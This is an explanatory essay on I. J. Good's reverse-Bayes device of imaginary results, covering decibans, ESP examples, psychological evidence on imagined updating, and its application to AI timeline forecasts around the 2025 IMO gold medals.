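# I. J. Good's device of imaginary results and its use for probabilities about AI

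## How the method works: Bayes' theorem in reverse

The device of imaginary results is a method for finding out how strongly a person believes a claim when they cannot directly name a probability. The person imagines a piece of evidence, judges how probable the claim would be given that evidence, and then uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, in reverse to work out the probability they must hold today. The method is most useful where data are scarce, as they are on the questions of when transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) will arrive and whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Some of the reasoning about both questions closely resembles this method, though the people doing it mostly do not mention I. J. Good.

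The British mathematician Irving John Good (1916–2009) learned Bayesian statistics from Alan Turing while they worked on the German naval Enigma cipher at Bletchley Park (Zabell, *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, 2023). He set out the device of imaginary results in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, which he drafted in 1946 and published in 1950.

The device is useful because most people have no clear feeling for very small or very large probabilities. Someone who thinks telepathy very unlikely may have no idea whether to call it one in a million or one in a trillion, although starting at one in a trillion means needing evidence a million times stronger to be convinced. The same person can usually tell when they are in doubt. The physicist E. T. Jaynes took up the device in the chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* of his 2003 textbook, and held that people have definite feelings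 about plausibility only near even odds. He advised imagining an experiment and asking how much evidence would leave one "very perplexed and unsure". Answering "zero" does not solve the problem, because no amount of evidence can change the mind of someone who gives a claim probability zero.

### Odds, Bayes factors and decibans

A *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before a given piece of evidence, and a *posterior* is its probability after that evidence, which may be real or imagined. *Odds* are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 2/3 gives odds of 2. The *Bayes factor* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

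Good used a die as an illustration in *Weight of Evidence* (1985). Suppose the die is either fair or loaded so that it lands on six one third of the time. A six has probability 1/3 if the die is loaded and 1/6 if it is fair, so rolling one gives a Bayes factor of 2 in favour of loading. A roll other than six has probability 2/3 if the die is loaded and 5/6 if it is fair, so it gives a factor of 4/5, which is slight evidence against loading.

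Bayes' theorem connects these quantities. The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E, written P(H | E), equals P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E). Write the same line for "not H", divide one by the other, and P(E) cancels:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

An ordinary Bayesian analysis begins with the prior odds and multiplies. Good's device uses the same equation the other way round:

**prior odds = posterior odds ÷ Bayes factor**

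Repeated multiplication is awkward, so Good worked with the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which he called the *weight of evidence*. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the weights of successive pieces of evidence add up. Turing's unit for it was the *deciban* (db), ten times the logarithm to base 10, so 10 db multiplies the odds by 10 and 20 db by 100. The name came from Banbury, the town where the codebreakers' worksheets were printed. The link was still secret in 1950, and Good used "decibels" in his book instead, as did Jaynes. One deciban is a factor of about 5/4, and Good thought it was roughly the smallest weight of evidence people can perceive. In the die example, a six adds 3 db to the case for loading and any other number subtracts 1 db.

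Odds go on the same scale, with evens at zero.

| Probability | Odds | Decibans |
|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 9 | +9.5 |
| 2/3 | 2 | +3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/10 | 1/9 | −9.5 |
| about 1 in 1,000 | 1/1,000 | −30 |
| about 1 in 10 billion | 10⁻¹⁰ | −100 |
| about 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | −200 |

### The steps

Jaynes gave his readers an exercise in using the device in the chapter's section *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*. The first steps here come from his hints for that exercise.

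1. State the hypothesis H and a single rival, and suppose for the moment that there is no third possibility. Let H be the side you are inclined to disbelieve.
2. Imagine evidence E that would count in favour of H, and choose it so that you can calculate its probability under H and under the rival.
3. Divide the probability under H by the probability under the rival. The result is the Bayes factor.
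4. Suppose that E has really happened, and judge the odds you would then give H. If you have no clear answer, make the imagined evidence stronger or weaker until you would be near evens.
5. Divide those posterior odds by the Bayes factor to get your prior odds. In decibans, subtract the weight of evidence.
6. Repeat with different imagined evidence. If the priors disagree, at least one of your judgments has to change.

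If evidence would leave a person exactly at evens, the posterior odds are 1, so the prior odds are 1 divided by the Bayes factor. Jaynes saw no harm in pretending that only two possibilities exist. He argued that the device works on any state of knowledge one chooses to imagine, even if it isn't the real one.

### Good's example: extrasensory perception

Good illustrated the method with extrasensory perception (ESP), where sceptics and enthusiasts will never agree on a reasonable starting probability. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, retell the example from Good's 1950 book as perhaps the first published calculation of this kind. In it, someone guesses a series of random digits from 0 to 9 and gets every one right. If the guesser has ESP, the run was certain. If not, each guess had one chance in ten of being right,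 and a run of n correct guesses had probability (1/10)ⁿ. The Bayes factor is therefore 10ⁿ. Each correct guess multiplies the odds on ESP by 10, which adds 10 db.

If a person would think ESP more likely than not after a run of twenty, their posterior odds are above 1, and dividing by 10²⁰ puts their prior odds above 10⁻²⁰. If the same person would still disbelieve in ESP after a run of three, their posterior odds are below 1, and dividing by 1,000 puts their prior odds below 10⁻³. Their prior odds are therefore between −200 and −30 db.

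That range is very wide, but most people could not have given even that much without help, and further questions narrow it. If six correct digits would still look like luck, the prior odds are below 10⁻⁶. If ten would leave the person torn, the prior odds are close to 10⁻¹⁰, or −100 db, the figure Jaynes gave for himself. The range stops narrowing when the person no longer knows how to answer the next question.

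An answer in the form of a range fit Good's view of probability. In his 1950 book, as he recalled in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (2003), he stressed that subjective probabilities are only partially ordered. This means that a person can judge which of two claims is more probable for some pairs of claims but not for all. He compared this with taste in food: a diner may notice no difference in merit between steak and chicken, or between chicken and lobster, and still find steak better than lobster. On this view a probability has an upper and a lower value, and Good used single numbers mainly because they are simpler to explain.

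Late in life he grew dissatisfied with intervals too, because their ends are arbitrary. Someone who puts a prior between −200 and −30 db does not really think that −199 is as plausible as −115, or that −201 is impossible. Good preferred to represent the uncertainty in decibans with a normal (bell-shaped) curve, which a person can fix by judging its quartiles. If the quartiles are −130 and −100 db, the curve has its centre at −115 and a standard deviation of about 22. Part of the appeal is that sums of independent normal quantities are themselves normal, so a person can add further weights of evidence to the curve even when those are vague as well.

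The factor of 10 per digit assumes that a person with ESP is never wrong. Suppose instead that such a person is right half the time. A correct digit then has probability 1/2 under ESP and 1/10 under chance, which gives a factor of 5. Twenty correct digits in a row give 5²⁰, or roughly 10¹⁴. Someone who would believe in this weaker kind of ESP after twenty digits therefore has prior odds above roughly 10⁻¹⁴, a bound a million times higher than the one for perfect ESP.

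A person who has both versions of ESP in mind can average their Bayes factors, using a theorem from Good's 1950 book that Zabell reprints. Under the theorem, the Bayes factor for a hypothesis with several versions is the average of the versions' factors, each weighted by the probability of that version if the hypothesis is true. If perfect ESP has a weight of one in a thousand and the half-right kind has the rest, twenty correct digits give a Bayes factor of about 10¹⁷, nearly all of it from the perfect version. The definition of ESP can therefore change the prior by several powers of ten.

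### Why the reversal is legitimate

A person can work from the posterior to the prior because any two of the three quantities in the odds formula determine the third. This can look like reasoning from the conclusion, but Good answered that the words "prior" and "posterior" are misleading. Bayes' theorem requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another, as Held and colleagues also explain, and doesn't specify which to judge first.

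Some of these quantities are easier to judge than others, and the prior is often not the easiest. Good's favourite example was a juror. The odds of guilt before any evidence are hard to settle, since they depend on whether one treats the accused as a random inhabitant of the world, of the town or of the village where the crime took place. Good thought the odds were less difficult to estimate at some intermediate stage of the trial. If a juror is at even odds after hearing testimony with a Bayes factor of 1,000, the juror has in effect started from odds of 1 in 1,000, which is about right for a random resident of a village of a thousand people. Good also suggested imagining that the evidence had arrived in a different order, splitting it into pieces, and checking that the judgments agree.

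Good defended the reversal in a discussion among statisticians published as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). He imagined ESP results, this time with forty cards, each equally likely to be any of five types. Guessing all forty by luck has probability 5⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸. Anyone who would believe in the guesser's powers after forty correct guesses must already give ESP a probability above that, and so has "discovered something" about their own state of mind without running the experiment. Good's chance hypothesis assumed that the experiment was accurate and free of cheating, conscious or otherwise. Jaynes's analysis of reported ESP scores focuses on the case where a reader cannot assume this.

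C. B. Winsten, who spoke next, agreed that people can learn about initial probabilities from final ones but doubted that the results should be called probabilities. When someone draws balls from an urn of known contents, the initial probabilities are given and the theorem is applied to them. In Good's procedure, an observer reports how strong the evidence would have to be, and the statistician deduces numbers that would account for the report. Winsten wanted to call these numbers "weights" and thought they would count as probabilities only if the observer went on to use them in a further experiment. He later asked Savage, the American statistician whose lecture had opened the discussion, whether the two ways of measuring a prior differed. Savage replied that they did not refer to different kinds of probability, and that for anyone who takes consistency seriously "it is equally legitimate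 to argue in either direction".

Savage's reply is right about the logic, but Winsten had a point about a single imagined result. A prior calculated from one judgment can never turn out wrong, because it only restates that judgment. The prior starts to constrain a person when it has to agree with something else. For example, someone who would give even odds on ESP after ten correct digits should give odds of 100 to 1 on it after twelve. If they would still give even odds after twelve, they do not yet have a consistent prior. The repetition in step 6 is meant to reveal such inconsistencies.

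A person may arrive at different priors depending on the size of the experiment they imagine. Suppose they are estimating a probability near one half, such as the chance of heads for a slightly biased coin. If they imagine a thousand tosses, they will probably be content with a prior spread evenly over a narrow interval around one half. If they imagine an enormous experiment, they may find that they would accept a real but very small departure from one half, and so need what Good called a "very curious sharply peaked" prior. In principle, they should consider every possible result in advance and settle on one prior that serves for all of them. Good conceded that this might be very difficult, and that a person might begin to doubt their original judgments when a surprising result really happened.

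Another objection is that the reversal permits cheating, because people can choose the conclusion they want and work backwards to a prior that delivers it. Held and colleagues trace this objection to a 2004 textbook by Anthony O'Hagan and Jonathan Forster, and cite David Cox's 2006 reply that the reversal does not inevitably lead to cheating. They add that anyone can compare a prior found this way with what people already know. For example, an enthusiast who wants three correct digits to show that the guesser is telepathic has to defend prior odds of more than 1 in 1,000. The objection is strongest when the data are real and the investigator cares about the result. With imagined data there is no result yet to protect, although someone who wants a particular prior can still adjust their answers to get it.

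Statisticians have since built a small family of "reverse-Bayes" methods, most of which use real evidence where Good used imaginary evidence. In the Analysis of Credibility, which Robert Matthews introduced in 2001, the analyst takes a statistically significant result and calculates how sceptical a person would have to be beforehand to remain unconvinced by it. Readers can then ask whether that much scepticism is reasonable. Held and colleagues also use the reversal to remove evidence from a finished analysis. Their example pools seven trials of corticosteroids in hospital patients with COVID-19, in which treatment multiplied the odds of death by about 0.66. Precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate, adds up across the trials, so they can remove a trial by subtraction. Removing the large RECOVERY trial cuts the precision from 83.8 to 36.1 and moves the estimate from 0.66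 to about 0.77. They use the result as a prior to check whether RECOVERY conflicts with the other six trials, and find very little conflict.

### The total-probability check

Another piece of arithmetic links present beliefs to imagined evidence, and it needs no Bayes factor. A present probability must equal the average of the probabilities one might hold later, weighted by how likely each is:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

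Suppose someone is estimating the probability that a firm will go bankrupt within three years. They think there is a 10% chance that the firm will lose its largest customer this year. They would put the probability of bankruptcy at 60% if it does and 5% if it does not. Their current probability of bankruptcy must then be 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 10.5%. If they also say it is about 3%, they contradict themselves.

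Even without the 5% there is something to learn. The last term in the formula cannot be negative, so

P(H) ≥ P(E) × P(H | E)

and the person must give bankruptcy at least 6% today. The inequality supplies a floor and hardly any ceiling: with only the 10% and the 60% to go on, the present probability could be as high as 96%. The full equation also rules out a common kind of muddle. If losing the customer would raise the probability of bankruptcy, then keeping the customer must lower it, at least a little. Nobody can coherently expect to be more worried whatever happens.

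The check is thus a second way to get a prior, using the probability of the evidence instead of the Bayes factor. Trying both ways on one question is a good test of the answers. Moving from 10.5% to 60% multiplies the odds by almost 13, so to be consistent, the person must also think that losing the customer is about 13 times as probable for a firm heading for bankruptcy as for one that will survive. If they would have said 4 times, Good's formula gives them a prior of about 27%, and they have to decide which of their numbers they trust least.

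Which route is more practical depends on the evidence. When a stranger guesses twenty digits in a row, the Bayes factor takes one line to calculate, but nobody can judge the overall probability of the run directly. For a person whom the run would leave at even odds on ESP, that probability is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, half from luck and half from ESP, but working it out requires the prior they were looking for. In the example of the firm and its customer, the overall probability of the loss is easier to judge than the Bayes factor, because people forecast such events all the time, while no model of chance gives the probability of the loss under each hypothesis.

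## The two judgments it needs, and how they fail

A person using the device must judge how probable the imagined evidence is under each hypothesis and what they would believe after seeing it. Bayes' theorem will turn these two judgments into a prior even if they are bad. In Good's ESP example, the probability of the evidence seems to require almost no judgment, because a lucky guesser has a one in ten chance of getting each digit right. Jaynes used a published ESP experiment to show that this calculation leaves out a great deal.

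### Mrs Stewart's score

In the experiment, which Soal and Bateman reported in 1954, Gloria Stewart guessed cards with one chance in five of being right by luck. Luck alone would give about 7,420 correct guesses in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. According to the report, she made 9,410. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, Jaynes compared luck with a telepathic ability to name 25.36% of the cards, exactly the rate she achieved. The Bayes factor in favour of telepathy is about 10¹³⁶, or 1,360 db. Choosing the rate after seeing the score inflates this factor, but only by about 20 db if every rate was equally likely beforehand. Someone who began at −100 db should therefore end near +1,260 db, practically certain that Mrs Stewart was telepathic.

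Jaynes was not persuaded, and he thought his doubt was rational. The calculation allows only two explanations, but a reader of the report can think of many more. Mrs Stewart may have used a small mirror, the experimenters may have made clerical errors or left out her bad days, or someone may have invented the whole thing. Jaynes called all of these "deception", whether or not anyone intended it. A fraud can produce a score of 9,410 as easily as a telepath can, so the score is about equally probable under both and barely changes the odds between them.

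Suppose a reader starts by assigning a probability of 1 in 10 billion to ESP, 1 in 1,000 to deception, and the rest to luck. The score nearly rules out luck. Deception is still ten million times as likely as ESP, so its probability rises from 0.1% to almost 100%. The probability of ESP also rises, to about 1 in 10 million, but a better score cannot raise it further. To convince this reader, the experimenters would have to make deception less likely than ESP.

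Laplace noticed the same effect two centuries ago in people who recount miracles. Jaynes met it in his own work when he and G. L. Bretthorst found a way to estimate the frequencies in a signal with orders of magnitude better resolution than the usual method. Jaynes thought other researchers would have believed a 50% improvement at once, but at first they did not believe one this large. They accepted it after Jaynes and Bretthorst gave away programs that doubters could run on their own data. Educated people also wrongly dismissed meteorites as folklore, until a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments for French scientists to study.

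Deception can spoil an imagined experiment as well. Suppose the same reader imagines a stranger guessing digits and forgets to rule out tricks. After three correct digits they are torn between luck and something else, so they report even odds. The device then returns a prior of −30 db, which they take as their prior for ESP when it is actually their prior for trickery. If they judge only ESP, they never reach even odds, however long the run, and may wrongly conclude that they give ESP a probability of zero.

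Jaynes answered by imagining a world in which ESP and luck are the only possibilities. His −100 db describes his belief in ESP in that world, and he saw no reason for the existence of frauds to change it. He was right in this case, because ruling out deception doesn't change the ratio of ESP to luck. Luck already had 99.9% of the probability, so the odds on ESP are almost the same in the imaginary world as in the real one.

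The answer fails when the neglected explanations are likely. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 10%, its chosen rival also has 10%, and other explanations share the remaining 80%. The imaginary world then gives the hypothesis a probability of 50%. To recover the real probability, the person must multiply that 50% by the 20% chance that either of the two is true, which is another prior that the device does not supply. Jaynes's world also needs a rival under which someone can calculate the probability of the evidence. Luck can be that rival in guessing games, but most questions have no equivalent.

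### Caesar's missing crypt

Jaynes's exercise asks readers to measure their belief in claims such as that Julius Caesar existed, that dinosaurs survive in remote places, or that seat belts do more harm than good. One reader got stuck on Caesar and described the attempt in a LessWrong post titled *I need help*. Because Caesar's existence seemed very likely, the reader imagined three discoveries that together would raise real doubt about it: Caesar's crypt is missing from the emperors' burial place, a reliable Arab historian of Rome never mentions him, and a second such historian doesn't either.

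The reader thought all three discoveries were close to certain if Caesar was a myth. It was harder to judge how probable they were if he was real. For the crypt, the reader recalled two monarchs whose bodies had been removed from their graves, the Russian tsar False Dmitry I and the pharaoh Akhenaten, and counted about 350 rulers in their two lines. That gives a probability of 2/350 and a Bayes factor of 175, or 22 db. The reader had no idea where to start with the historians, and gave up.

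The missing numbers matter a great deal. If each historian of Rome had one chance in ten of leaving out a real Caesar, the three discoveries together give a factor of 17,500. If the chance was one in a thousand, the factor is 175 million. The reader's prior odds against Caesar being a myth could therefore be anywhere between 17,500 to 1 and 175 million to 1. Both figures also assume that the historians wrote independently. If one copied from the other, the second historian's silence adds almost no evidence.

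Even the figure for the crypt is doubtful, because the reader imagined a world without Caesar but did not work out what else would be different in it. A commenter pointed out that a great many reports of Caesar exist, so if he was a myth, somebody worked hard to invent him and would probably have faked a crypt too. A missing crypt is then no longer close to certain if Caesar was a myth, and the Bayes factor shrinks.

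Jaynes advised choosing evidence whose probability can be calculated. One could do this by imagining a machine that answers questions about the past and is wrong one time in ten, independently each time. Every answer that Caesar never lived multiplies the odds that he was a myth by 9. If five such answers would leave someone at even odds, their prior odds that he was a myth are about 1 to 59,000.

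The invented machine makes the probability of the evidence easy to calculate, but makes it harder for people to judge what they would believe after seeing it. They have to imagine hearing a machine unlike any they have met report five times that Caesar never existed. Most people would sooner suspect that the machine had jammed than believe it, much as they would suspect Mrs Stewart of a trick. Realistic evidence has the opposite drawback, because people can picture their reaction to it but cannot calculate its probability. Imagined evidence about AI is mostly realistic, since a milestone can have several explanations and no rule of chance gives its probability under any of them.

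### Misjudging one's own reaction

Another commenter on the Caesar post warned about base-rate neglect, the tendency to pay too little attention to how probable a claim was before the evidence came in. A person with this habit feels torn too soon, and so ends up with too high a prior for an improbable claim. People can also give the evidence itself too little weight, which has the opposite effect. A simple formula covers both errors:

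felt log odds = a × prior log odds + b × weight of evidence

A perfect Bayesian has a = 1 and b = 1. Base-rate neglect means that a is below 1, and underreaction to evidence means that b is below 1. The device asks for the weight of evidence W that would bring the felt log odds to zero. Write L for the true prior log odds and set the formula to zero:

0 = aL + bW, so W = −(a/b) × L

The device then takes the prior to be −W, which is (a/b) × L. The table gives the results for someone whose true prior is −40 db, or about 1 in 10,000.

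| a | b | Evidence needed to reach even odds | Prior the device reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 db | −40 db |
| 1 | 0.5 | 80 db | −80 db |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 db | −20 db |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 db | −40 db |

A person whose prior is 1 in 10,000 will appear to hold one of 1 in 100 million if they give the evidence half its proper weight, and one of 1 in 100 if they give the prior half its proper weight. If they underweight both equally, the errors cancel. For a given ratio a/b, the error in decibels is proportional to the prior's distance from even odds. A ratio of 0.8 moves a prior of −10 db by only 2 db, but it moves a prior of −100 db by 20 db, which is a factor of 100 in the odds. The device is therefore least reliable for extreme probabilities, where people most need help.

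Asking for more than one posterior reveals b but not a. Suppose someone needs 80 db of evidence to reach even odds and 100 db to reach odds of 10 to 1. The second target is 10 db above the first but takes 20 db more evidence, so b must be 0.5. The formula then gives aL = −40 db, which fits a person with a = 1 and a prior of −40 db as well as it fits one with a = 0.5 and a prior of −80 db. Further targets do not help, because a and L only ever appear multiplied together. To measure a, an experimenter has to tell people the prior and watch how they use it, and people may not treat a prior they have been given like one of their own.

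### Evidence seen and evidence imagined

Psychologists have measured b since the 1960s, mostly with two bags of poker chips or balls in different mixtures. A participant sees chips drawn from one bag and estimates how likely it is to be each of the two. Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards found in 1966 that people revise their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, which is called conservatism. In a 2019 review of errors in belief updating, Daniel Benjamin estimated b at 0.86 for experiments in which participants were paid for accuracy and saw a single draw, with equally likely bags and mirror-image mixtures. He also found that people tend to give prior odds too little weight, so a is usually below 1 as well.

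In most of these experiments people react to evidence they can see, whereas people using the device must react to evidence that does not exist. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, tested whether this difference matters. Each of their 450 participants went through ten pairs of bags, and the two bags in a pair were always equally likely. A third of the participants saw the colour of the ball before giving a probability. Another third gave the probability they would assign if the ball turned out to be one particular colour, and the rest did so for both colours side by side.

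Participants who saw the ball were off by 7.2 percentage points on average, and those who imagined a single colour were off by about 11. The estimate of b fell from 0.76 to 0.63. For a person with a = 1 and a true prior of −40 db, these estimates of b give reported priors of −53 and −63 db, so having to imagine the evidence makes the claim look ten times less probable. Of 38 economists surveyed beforehand, only one expected imagined evidence to make the errors larger.

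Imagining both colours removed the extra error when the two bags were mirror images, so that blue favoured one bag exactly as strongly as orange favoured the other, but not when the bags were lopsided. Much of the evidence people would want to imagine is lopsided. For example, a firm's loss of its largest customer is alarming, while another year with that customer is only mildly reassuring. Participants who imagined only one colour got worse over the ten rounds, by 0.4 points a round, so practice alone doesn't seem to fix the problem.

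In a 2024 version of the paper, Aina and colleagues conclude that imagined evidence seems less informative to people than real evidence does. The gap widened as the evidence got stronger, which is a problem for a method that often calls for very strong evidence. An orange ball from one of their lopsided pairs gave about 11 db of evidence, compared with 200 db for Good's twenty digits. They also cite newer experiments in which people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If so, b is not constant, and a correction worked out from single balls won't apply to a long run of guesses.

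An earlier experiment found a larger gap on a question with no bags or known mixtures. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked Princeton students how likely Bill Clinton was to have won or lost a swing state in the 1992 presidential election. Students who had just seen his result in another state gave an average probability of 0.64 that the second state went the same way. Students who only supposed that result gave 0.53, barely above the 0.51 given by a control group with no information about another state. The students who learned the result were also closer to the truth, while those who supposed it scored about as well as if they had answered 50% every time. Each group had only twenty students.

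Zhao and colleagues suggest that people cannot simulate what really believing something would do to their other beliefs. They ask readers to imagine that lions have been found roaming the neighbourhood, and to predict what probabilities they would then give to other events. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (Ellis and Spiegler, 2026) turns a similar idea into a mathematical model. In the model, a person works out the consequences of a fact through a network of related variables, and takes fewer steps when the fact is only imagined. Someone who imagines the lions might think of staying indoors but not of closed schools and empty shops. Such a person can also fail the total-probability check.

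People also misjudge how much evidence they will use. In *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2018), Klein and O'Brien found across seven studies that participants expected to look at more evidence before deciding than they actually did. Holzmeister and colleagues successfully replicated one of the experiments in 2024, in a project where only 14 of 26 replications succeeded. Someone who similarly overestimates how much evidence would leave them in doubt will get too extreme a prior from the device. These studies dealt largely with impressions, such as opinions of other people, where there is no correct amount of evidence, so the participants' forecasts may have been more sensible than their quick decisions.

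Imagined evidence thus tends to move the reported prior away from even odds, while base-rate neglect moves it back toward them. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger for a claim at −40 db, because the bags started at exactly even odds and the swing states started close to them.

### Imagined samples and impossible priors

Statisticians can also use imagined data to set a prior for a quantity, such as the share of voters who support a proposal. In 1967 Robert Winkler compared several ways of eliciting such priors. In one, people said how a hypothetical future sample would change their estimate. In another, they said how large a sample their present knowledge was equivalent to. Both methods produced narrower priors than direct questions about probabilities did, so people appeared more confident.

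Conservatism would explain this result. Suppose someone's knowledge of the proposal is worth ten imaginary observations, five voters in favour and five against. They imagine a poll of ten people in which eight are in favour. Together these make 13 in favour out of 20, so their estimate should rise from 50% to 65%. If it rises only half as far, to 57.5%, the statistician works backwards and finds a prior worth thirty observations (15 and 8 make 23 out of 40), three times as many as the person's knowledge is worth.

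Random errors may do less damage. *A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution* simulated errors in people's answers and found that a method based on Good's device was less sensitive to them than an earlier method by Chaloner and Duncan. This is reassuring only to the extent that real mistakes resemble the simulated ones, and a consistent habit of underreacting is not a random error.

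Some answers fit no prior. If the person in the polling example says that their estimate would jump from 50% to 85%, which is higher than the poll's own 80%, the implied prior is worth −1.4 observations. Held and colleagues state the corresponding rule for quantities with normal uncertainty. The precisions of the prior and the data add up to the precision of the posterior, so a posterior less precise than the imagined data implies a prior with negative precision, which cannot exist.

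It is easy to name a posterior that no prior could produce. Suppose a large poll has a standard error of 2 percentage points, and so a precision of 1/4. If someone says they would still be uncertain by 3 points after seeing it, their posterior has a precision of 1/9. The implied prior then has a precision of 1/9 − 1/4, or about −0.14, which is impossible. The person probably doesn't believe the poll is as accurate as its standard error implies, because pollsters can reach the wrong people or respondents can lie. Jaynes had the same doubt about Mrs Stewart. The remedy is to include that doubt in the probability of the evidence by giving the imagined poll a larger error.

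A person's answers can imply a prior that is possible but still poor. Suppose the same poll puts support at 50%, and the person says they would then believe 52%, give or take 1.9 points. The implied prior is about 70%, give or take 6. If they say 53% instead, the implied prior is about 81%. The poll is so much more precise than the prior that it almost entirely determines the posterior, and working backwards magnifies any error in the person's answer tenfold. If the imagined poll were about as vague as the prior, with a standard error of 6 points, a one-point error would move the prior by only two points.

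## AI timelines: imagined milestones and imagined years

AI forecasters sometimes state in advance how a particular result would change their minds, and Good's arithmetic can show whether their numbers are consistent. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made such a statement in early 2022, in a post called *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which high-school students attempt six hard problems. Christiano gave an 8% probability that an AI would reach gold-medal level at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, gave 16%.

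Christiano added that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to roughly 40%. He did not mention Good, and he stated his prior openly, so there was no need to infer it. But we can work backwards from his figures to some judgments he did not state.

### What the forecast implied

A probability of 25% gives odds of 1/3, and 40% gives odds of 2/3. The Bayes factor is therefore 2, or 3 db, the same as for a single six in Good's die example. The 8% then determines how likely Christiano must have thought a gold medal was in each kind of future:

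P(gold | transformative AI by 2040) = 0.08 × 0.40 ÷ 0.25 = 12.8%

P(gold | no transformative AI by 2040) = 0.08 × 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 6.4%

By the total-probability check, if no AI won gold he should have dropped to (0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40) ÷ 0.92, or about 23.7%.

The 12.8% seems low. In a future where AI transforms the world by 2040, the AI of 2025 is at most fifteen years away from doing so, yet at 12.8% it has only about a one in eight chance of matching the best high-school students at mathematics. Suppose Christiano had made it 25% and kept his overall 8%. The probability of gold in the other futures would then have been only 2.3%, the Bayes factor would have been almost 11, and a gold medal should have raised his probability of transformation by 2040 to 78%. His 40% therefore depends heavily on the 12.8%, which he probably never thought about.

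Christiano had reasons for keeping the factor small. He said the forecast mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and success would have little direct effect on the economy. On that view, a medal is only loosely connected to transformative AI, and a factor of 2 is defensible.

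Christiano thought there was a 92% chance of a result that would lower his estimate by just over one percentage point. Anyone who picks a surprising milestone as imagined evidence will probably wait years and learn very little.

### The medal arrives

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six IMO problems. Three former medallists graded each proof, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), and the model scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. Google also announced a gold-level result. According to a comment under Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

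Neither company's model solved the sixth problem, which was by far the hardest. In 2022 Christiano had given a separate 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the four contests, and wrote that gold medals without that solution would move his probability in the same direction but not as far. By his own rule, the medal should have left it between 25% and 40%.

Christiano does not appear to have published a new figure for 2040. In March 2026 he wrote that the world was "around the 90th percentile" of his 2021 timelines, meaning that AI had advanced faster than he had then thought at all likely. He added that transformative AI within one to four years was consistent with existing trends. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) quotes the statement and agrees with it in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Christiano's statement suggests a much bigger change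 of mind than the one he had imagined, but so much else had happened by then that nobody can tell how much of the change was due to the medal.

The bet was also meant to test the forecasters. Yudkowsky's probability of an AI winning gold was twice Christiano's, so Christiano first proposed that anyone who trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if an AI won. A commenter preferred a factor of 1.05, since neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano largely agreed and moved his proposal to a footnote.

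### Different ways to win gold

An AI could have won gold for reasons that had little to do with transformative AI. It might have seen the questions during training, or been good only at contest problems. Christiano's terms dealt with the first possibility by requiring an AI built before the contest, whose problems are new each year, but they did not rule out the second. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest pointed out that software could already solve most geometry problems mechanically, and that in 2015 the five easiest problems had all been of types that suit a machine. The commenter thought a specialised program could have scored 35 points that year without coming close to solving the sixth problem.

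A forecaster who imagines "gold" is averaging over all of these cases. Suppose half of Christiano's 8% came from medals won through an easy paper or a narrow skill, and that such medals were equally likely whether or not transformative AI was near. After one of those medals, his probability that transformative AI was near would have stayed at 25%. For the average to be 40%, it must have risen to 55% after a more impressive medal. How much he should update therefore depends heavily on which kind of medal was won.

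Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the research group Epoch AI published *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, which set out which results would generate hype and which would be informative. This approach is closely related to Good's method. The follow-up, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), attributed the uninformative result to bad luck. On a difficulty scale devised by the coach of the US team, the five problems the models solved rated between 5 and 25, and the one they missed rated 50. Google's Deep Think model had already solved a US olympiad problem rated 30 that May. A problem of intermediate difficulty would have been a real test, but the 2025 contest did not contain one. Epoch AI did find the models' reliability impressive, since they had a single attempt at each problem and left no gaps in their five proofs.

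The exam paper was a lucky one, but the winner was not the specialised program that the commenter had in mind. OpenAI said that its model used only general-purpose techniques and was not built for the olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) called this the most impressive thing about the result.

Epoch AI compared the medal with what AI could do in the summer of 2025, whereas Christiano had compared it with what AI could do in early 2022. A gold medal had become much less surprising in between, after Google's AlphaProof system solved four of the six problems in 2024. Suppose someone shared Christiano's figures in 2022 but gave gold a 50% chance just before the 2025 contest. If nothing else had changed their mind, their probability of transformative AI by 2040 should already have been about 32%, halfway between 23.7% and 40%. The medal itself would then have raised it by only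 8 more points.

### Imagined results expire

Once a result has happened, it is useless as imagined evidence. Someone who asks in 2026 what they would believe if an AI won an olympiad gold medal is only asking what they believe now. If they then treat the medal as new evidence, they count it twice.

In mathematics, such imagined results have quickly become real. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, warned against reading too much into the olympiad medals. He pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while high-quality research takes months or years. He allowed that the obstacles to AI doing such research might be overcome soon. At the time, an original result by an AI would have made good imagined evidence.

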